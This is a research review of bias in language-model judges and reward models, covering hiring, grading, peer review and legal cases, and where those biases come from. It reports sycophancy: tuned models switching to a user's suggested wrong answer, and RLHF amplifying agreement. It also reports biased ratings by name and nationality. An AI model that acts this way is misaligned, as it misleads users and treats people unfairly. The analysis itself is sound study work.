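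A model can reject some applicants because of their names and still show an average gap of zero. GPT-5.4 mini gave the two applicants different answers in 1,775 of 24,024 pairs, or 7.4%. It favored the white name in 871 of these and the Black name in 904, so the differences almost cancelled out. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers in only 5.8% of pairs, but more than two thirds of those favored the white name. GPT-5.4 mini's differences may have come from particular names or from chance variation in its answers.

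The comparison between model generations has some weak points. It relies on a single model from 2023. GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test under the same instructions, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also turned off reasoning in the GPT-5 model they tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

The comparison with employers is even less direct, because the models judged new profiles for different job advertisements, in a bare data format. A real callback can also depend on several people, who else applied and perhaps screening software. The opposite signs are good evidence that most of these models did not inherit the employers' racial bias, but the exact difference in points is much less meaningful.

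*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) also found that a small average effect can hide differences. The researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate 10,800 invented freelancer profiles for 16 projects. The profiles had European male, European female or Arabic male first names. The names hardly affected the ratings on average, but the model weighted skills and experience differently depending on the group. The researchers, who work for a freelance marketplace, explain how recruiters could rate the same profiles, but they haven't run that part of the experiment. It would give people and models the same material, which the hiring studies so far have not done.

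### Essays by non-native speakers

Essay scoring is useful here because people and models grade the same texts. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade about 5,600 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Trained human raters had already scored the essays from 1 to 6. The researchers gave GPT-4o a scoring guide and three graded examples, and averaged its scores over five wordings of the prompt.

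In separate requests, GPT-4o was asked to guess each student's gender and whether the student was a native English speaker. It guessed gender for only 8% of essays, and 92% of those guesses were right. It guessed language background for nearly every student and was right in 82% of cases.

The researchers then compared GPT-4o's scores with the human scores. The writer's gender made almost no difference to the gap between them. The effect of language background depended on whether GPT-4o had guessed it correctly. When it had, the gap was an average of 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers. When it had not, the gap was 0.04 points smaller for non-native speakers.

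GPT-4o may have marked the students it recognized as non-native differently because of their English, not because of their background. It scored the essays in a separate request, without its earlier guess, and the non-native speakers it recognized probably wrote the least native-sounding English. Among the writers it misclassified, its scoring errors were no larger for non-native speakers whose English looked native than for native speakers whose English looked foreign. A reaction to the English itself would also fit Wu and Aji's finding that GPT-4 penalized a learner's English much more than people did.

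The study doesn't make clear whether GPT-4o marked these students too low or too high. Some average errors in its regressions are negative, so an "error" must have a direction, but the researchers don't state which score they subtracted from which.

A further problem is that the human scores serve as the correct answers. Suppose an essay by a non-native speaker deserves a 4, but human raters tend to give such essays 3.5. A model that gives it a 4 is counted as half a point off, while a model with the same bias as the raters is counted as correct. The tiny gender gap could therefore mean that neither the human raters nor GPT-4o favored one gender, or that both favored the same gender equally.

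Researchers could separate these explanations by correcting only the grammar in an essay, or attaching different student names to it, and asking new human raters and a model to score both versions. Without such paired versions, the study can show where GPT-4o disagrees with human raters but not which of them is biased.

### Famous universities and peer review

Some academic journals hide authors' names from peer reviewers to keep reputation out of the decision. In *Prestige over merit* (2026), Howell, Wang and colleagues tested whether reputation sways GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. They credited ten recent papers from the journal *PNAS* to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or two little-known public universities in the same states. They also used 40 names to vary the author's gender and ethnicity, and left the author off some versions.

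At first, GPT-4o mini identified who had actually written six of the ten papers, because earlier drafts or news coverage had appeared in its training data. The researchers changed the titles and abstracts until it no longer did. They then had the model play an editor and a specialist reviewer, and collected more than 400,000 responses.

| Outcome | Effect of a little-known university |
|---|---|
| Editor's quality score | −1.0% |
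| Reviewer's quality score | −0.6% |
| Editor rejects without review | +0.02 points (could be chance) |
| Reviewer recommends rejection | +0.5 points, from 6.7% to 7.2% |

The lower editor scores are the most reliable of these results and appeared in all three fields tested, which were physical, biological and social science. The rise in rejections is barely statistically significant. Gender and ethnicity changed the quality scores by 0.3% or less on average. But being a woman raised the risk of rejection by 1.6 points more at a little-known university than at a famous one.

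Naming an author lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 points compared with anonymous papers, a larger effect than the choice of university had. So even papers from little-known universities did better than anonymous ones.

These results are less certain than the number of responses suggests. The model read the same ten papers thousands of times, and the researchers calculated their margins of error from differences between author names, not between papers. All ten had already passed review at a leading journal, and reputation might matter more for borderline papers, as Howell and colleagues expect.

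Alharbi reached the opposite conclusion, that author identity had no effect, after testing two open-weight models on 165 conference submissions, many of which human reviewers had rejected. Qwen2.5-VL's scores averaged 7.44 out of 10 when papers carried prestigious affiliations and 7.38 when they carried modest, invented ones. Pixtral-Large's scores averaged 7.13 and 7.08.

In relative terms, though, those differences are 0.8% and 0.7%, about the same size as the ones Howell and colleagues found. The two studies may therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, since only Howell and colleagues had enough responses to detect such a small difference. Alharbi's models also gave nearly every paper a similar score, including the ones that people rated poorly, so a label had little room to change the scores.

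Howell and colleagues cite a randomized trial of human reviewers at a leading economics journal, in which authors from top universities had a lower acceptance rate when reviewers couldn't see who had written the paper. GPT-4o mini's bias also favored famous universities. The trial may understate how much reputation matters to people, because reviewers often recognize well-known authors even when the journal hides their names.

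The sizes of the human and model biases can't be compared. The trial used real submissions and hid or showed who wrote them, while the model was given already published papers with invented authors. One study measured acceptances, and the other measured scores and rejection recommendations. Howell and colleagues state that they can't tell whether the model's bias is larger or smaller than the human one. They recommend giving the same anonymized papers to people and models.

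A busy reviewer might use a university's name as a shortcut because it is weak evidence about a researcher's resources and past work, but the model was given the whole text. The name also does not explain why GPT-4o mini treated women at little-known universities worse.

A model can associate gender with success without its reviews differing much by gender. GPT-4o mini's reviews showed almost no average difference between men and women. When Howell and colleagues asked a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, to invent CVs for the same authors, it gave tenure, a permanent academic post, to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women, compared with real US figures of 53.7% and 40.8%. These are different models, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is a reason to test judges on their verdicts rather than on the stereotypes in their writing.

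### Texts attributed to Chinese authors

An author's nationality can affect models' ratings much more than a university's name. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a University of Zurich news article, describes a 2025 experiment by Germani and Spitale. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote short texts on 24 controversial topics, such as vaccine mandates and climate policy, then rated how far they agreed with each text. The researchers either named no author or attributed the text to a person of a certain nationality or to another language model.

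When no author was given, agreement between the four models' ratings exceeded 90%. All four agreed with the same text much less when it was attributed to "a person from China". The drop was especially large for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, whose agreement with the text fell by up to 75% on geopolitical topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty.

The university suggests that DeepSeek expected a Chinese person to hold a different view. This resembles the party-label experiment, where models seem to have used prior information about each party. But those models had to interpret an unclear statement. In this experiment, they had to say whether they agreed with the text, and the author's nationality shouldn't change that if the meaning stays the same.

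No people rated these texts, so it is unknown whether the models are more or less biased than people. The results do show that the findings for Black names on job applications don't apply to every group. A model can slightly favor one minority when screening applicants and still be biased against another nationality when judging an argument.

### A sympathetic defendant

In the other rerun, Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal was based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). Rapoport, who reviewed the study with a federal judge, says the model and the judges received the same facts, lawyers' arguments, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the relevant statute.

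The case came in four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. A purely legal decision should depend on whether the lower court followed precedent, but not on how sympathetic the defendant is.

The judges' decisions depended on how sympathetic the defendant was. GPT-4o's did not, but they depended strongly on precedent. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, and none worked. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved much like GPT-4o.

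Whether GPT-4o avoided a human bias depends on which humans it is compared with. It avoided the bias of experienced judges but behaved like students, who had been taught the rules more recently and had never been judges. It is also debatable whether the judges were wrong. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a "formalist" judge, one who applies the rules strictly, but some lawyers think a good judge should also consider fairness in the individual case.

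The human result is less certain than the contrast suggests. With 31 judges, each version of the defendant had only about 15 or 16, so the difference between the two groups could be off by about 35 percentage points either way. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture by Posner, describes the defendant's character as influencing judges only "at the margins". That description is hard to reconcile with the sample size, because an influence that small would not normally be detectable with so few judges. The experiment also used only one case.

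A follow-up with a newer model used a different case, in which a passenger is hurt in a friend's car. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, Posner and Saran compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges and again varied how sympathetic the people involved were. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time. If that result was the same in every version of the case, sympathy can't have changed any of its decisions.

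Models do react to emotional appeals in other legal experiments. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had models play jurors with various backgrounds in controversial criminal cases. Emotional statements by the defendant influenced their verdicts, sometimes in the defendant's favor and sometimes against. But the study didn't give the same cases to human jurors. And a model that responds to emotion when playing a juror may still ignore it when asked to apply the law.

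Models can also favor one side when researchers don't vary how a case describes it. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) compared people's and chatbots' judgments of whether behavior was legally "reasonable". The chatbots' judgments varied less than people's and tended to be more favorable to the government and corporations. This difference in verdicts is not evidence of a cue effect. To find out whether the parties' names cause it, researchers would have to keep the facts the same and replace the corporation with a private person.

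## Whether model judges learn these biases from people

So far, "inherit" has meant only that a model's cue effect resembles the human one. The word usually also implies that the model got its bias from people. That causal claim has three premises, and each needs different evidence.

| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| People have the bias | Human verdicts on altered pairs |
| Their writing or ratings carry it | A count of how often the training data favor the feature, and proof that people produced those data |
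| Training on those data gives the judge the bias | Two judges trained alike, except that only one judge's data favor the feature |

Similar verdicts from people and a model support only the first premise. If both choose the answer with a list nine times in ten, the judge may have learned this from human ratings, from another model's labels, or from training data in which the answers with lists happened to be better. Different verdicts don't settle the question either, because a judge can exaggerate a slight human preference, and later training can remove or reverse a bias that the judge learned from people.

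The crowd workers who judged altered pairs for Bharadwaj and colleagues disliked padding and jargon and showed no overall preference for flattery. A model judge that favors these features therefore can't simply have learned to do so from raters like them.

### Three routes

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, mostly written by people. Developers then tune the resulting base model, first on example requests and answers, and later often on preference labels or on problems that a program can check. A bias could appear or disappear at any stage.

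| Route | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The base model already leans towards the bias, and judges built on the same base model resemble each other even if their tuning data differ |
| Human preference labels | Judges trained on the same labels resemble each other whatever their base model, and changing the labels changes the bias |
| Later tuning that weakens or reverses a bias | The bias shrinks or changes direction between an earlier and a later version of one model |

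In the job-application experiment, most newer models leaned towards Black names, while employers leaned towards white ones. This would be consistent with tuning having reversed the human bias, but the experiment compared different models, not versions of the same model. The preference for passages labeled as human could come from human writing that belittles machine prose, though the labeling experiments did not trace where it came from.

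### What the training labels favored

All four reward models in the altered-pair experiment were trained on the Skywork collection, a public set of preference labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues searched 2,500 of its pairs for the five features. When only one answer was structured as a list, the labels favored that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they favored it 54.4% of the time, which is close to even. If, say, 500 pairs differed in jargon, the 95% interval would run from 50% to 59%.

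The researchers also correlated the features with choices on the altered pairs. The average correlation over the five features was −0.12 for people, who tended slightly to choose the answer with less of a feature, and +0.36 for the reward model, which tended to choose the answer with more. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, but this ignores the minus sign.

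The conflict is clear for jargon, which the labels slightly favored but the crowd workers disliked. The researchers suggest that people notice a feature more when nothing else differs. Another possible reason is that most of the labels did not come from people.

### Who labeled the Skywork collection

The paper calls the preferred answers "human-chosen", but only 17% of the labels came from people, according to *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), the report that introduced the collection.

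| Part of the collection | Pairs | Share | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 59,539 | 73% | ArmoRM, a reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | People, combined with a fixed rule |

Even 17% is generous. In WildGuardMix, a refusal always beats a compliant answer if the request is harmful, and always loses if the request is harmless. These labels say little about anyone's taste in answers, so only HelpSteer2 is a plain record of human preferences. (The reward models learned from a slightly smaller second version of the collection, which probably has a similar mix.)

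The 65.5% figure therefore mostly describes the choices of another reward model. ArmoRM may have learned from people to favor lists, but that would need separate evidence, and it may not favor them at all. When Zhang and colleagues gave it 200 pairs of answers that differed only in list formatting, it chose the list 50.5% of the time. It chose bold text 98% of the time. Half of the Magpie pairs are math problems, where a step-by-step layout may simply accompany a more complete solution. Researchers could check whether people's labels show the same preferences by counting lists and jargon in HelpSteer2 alone.

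Other data do come from people. In nearly 50,000 votes by Chatbot Arena users, Zhang and colleagues found that preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, although the longer answers may also have been better. Human labels can also be unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their choices, and reward models trained on such labels still looked normal on standard tests.

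### How a slight preference becomes a rule

Most reward models learn from labels through the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If lists win 65.5% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers, the formula fits best when a list adds ln(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64 to the score. A 54.4% win rate for jargon gives a bonus of 0.18. But a judge that always picks the higher score will pick the list every time the answers are otherwise equal, rather than 65.5% of the time. It will also pick jargon every time, even though the bonus is much smaller.

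In practice the bonus varies from answer to answer, and other differences between answers also matter. In the altered pairs, the reward models usually scored lists higher but scored jargon higher only about half the time, so the slight preference for jargon in the labels did not become a strong preference in the models.

Training a chatbot with the reward model can amplify a bonus further. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized version of this training:

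new chance of an answer = old chance × e^(pressure × score) / constant

The pressure is how hard training pushes towards high scores, and the constant makes the chances add up to 1. A bonus for a feature therefore multiplies the odds of that feature by e^(pressure × bonus). The table applies this to a chatbot that starts with the feature in half of its answers, assuming nothing else affects the score.

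| Labels favoring the feature | Bonus | Answers with the feature at pressure 1 | At pressure 5 | At pressure 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54.4% | 0.18 | 54% | 71% | 97% |
| 65.5% | 0.64 | 66% | 96% | Almost 100% |

Shapira and colleagues tested this amplification on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, strengthening whichever preference the reward model already had. They attribute the preference for agreement to human raters, but they started with finished reward models and did not trace the labels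 used to train them.

### Changing the labels

Researchers can test whether labels cause a bias by changing the labels and training again. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers in which neither had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, most made this way, to teach the models to reject that feature.

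Average miscalibration, the rate of disagreement with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Most of the improvement in miscalibration came from vagueness (down 23 points) and jargon (down 17). Miscalibration rose slightly for lists and flattery, but the changes for these two and for length were within the margin of error.

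This shows that new labels can change a bias, but not that the old labels caused it. The researchers added counterexamples instead of removing the original labels, and counterexamples might also suppress a bias that came from pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues started with pairs labeled by GPT-4, deleted every example that contained bold text or lists, and trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on the rest. The model chose answers with lists 51% of the time and answers with bold text 57.5% of the time. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. These made up 0.7% of the data, or at most about 500 pairs, and raised the preference for lists to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favoring bold text raised the preference for bold text to 88%.

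A very small number of labels can therefore create a strong bias. But the researchers designed these labels, so the experiment shows how a human bias could enter a judge without showing that this has happened. The 57.5% for bold text may be a preference left over from the starting model, though with 200 test pairs it is barely distinguishable from chance.

To test this directly, researchers could train two judges using only human labels, one on the labels as they are and the other on a version balanced so that lists win half the time. They would then give the same altered pairs to both judges and to the people who supplied the labels.

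### Same tuning data, different starting models

A judge's preferences can come from its starting model as well as from the labels used to train it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical labels. They had each one score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version gave relatively high ranks to words about freedom and success, and the Gemma version to words about love and family. The two base models showed the same contrast before any tuning.

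With the Skywork labels, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. With a larger collection, about 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap, but both models still differed from a third one based on Qwen.

This is good evidence that a judge's preferences come partly from its starting model, but weaker evidence that those preferences come from people, because the study had no human raters. Llama and Gemma were both trained mostly on human writing, yet ended up with different preferences.

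In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of example instructions and on the other's. They repeated the tuning three times per set with different random seeds and measured 32 biases known from psychology. If the biases came mainly from the tuning data, models tuned on the same set should have shown similar patterns of bias.

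Instead, the profiles grouped more by starting model than by tuning data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which is 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are cleanly separate. Grouping by starting model scored 0.104, which is a weak separation, and grouping by tuning data scored 0.028. Publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the result doesn't prove that their pretraining text was responsible.

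### Before and after tuning

Comparisons of the same model before and after tuning seem to contradict this. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found that three human biases were stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five pairs of base and tuned models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. They counted how often a model that knew the right answer switched to the suggested wrong one.

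| Model | Switches by the base version | Switches by the tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | About 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | About 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | About 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | About 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | About 3,680 |

Qwen is the exception. Its developers had used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, so even the base version didn't learn from human writing alone. That may be why it behaved like a tuned model.

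In OLMo 2, the switch rate on questions the model could answer rose from 5.3% to 57.7% in the first tuning stage, before any training on preference labels. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found a steadier increase in OLMo 3. Its measure of total bias was about 18% in the base model, 36% after the first tuning stage, 46% after training on preferences and 52% after the final stage. Human preferences are an unlikely source of that last increase, because the final stage rewards answers that can be checked automatically.

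Both kinds of result can be true. Pretraining may determine which biases a model is prone to, while tuning determines how strongly they appear. Tuning may also train a model to give weight to everything in a request, including bad hints. The model would then defer to users much as people defer to each other, even if its tuning data contained no examples of that bias.

These experiments tested models answering questions, and the results may not hold when models act as judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that tuning made models' own writing more predictable but hardly changed how much they favored predictable writing when judging.

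Tuning can also weaken a human-like bias or produce its opposite. Tjuatja and colleagues found that Llama 2 models tuned with human feedback reacted less than their base versions to survey wording that sways people, but more to typos and scrambled letters. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites a study in which some intuitive errors of earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. In one test of whether prior beliefs distort logical reasoning, OLMo-7B went from almost no bias before tuning (a score of 0.04) to the opposite of the human bias after it (−0.32).
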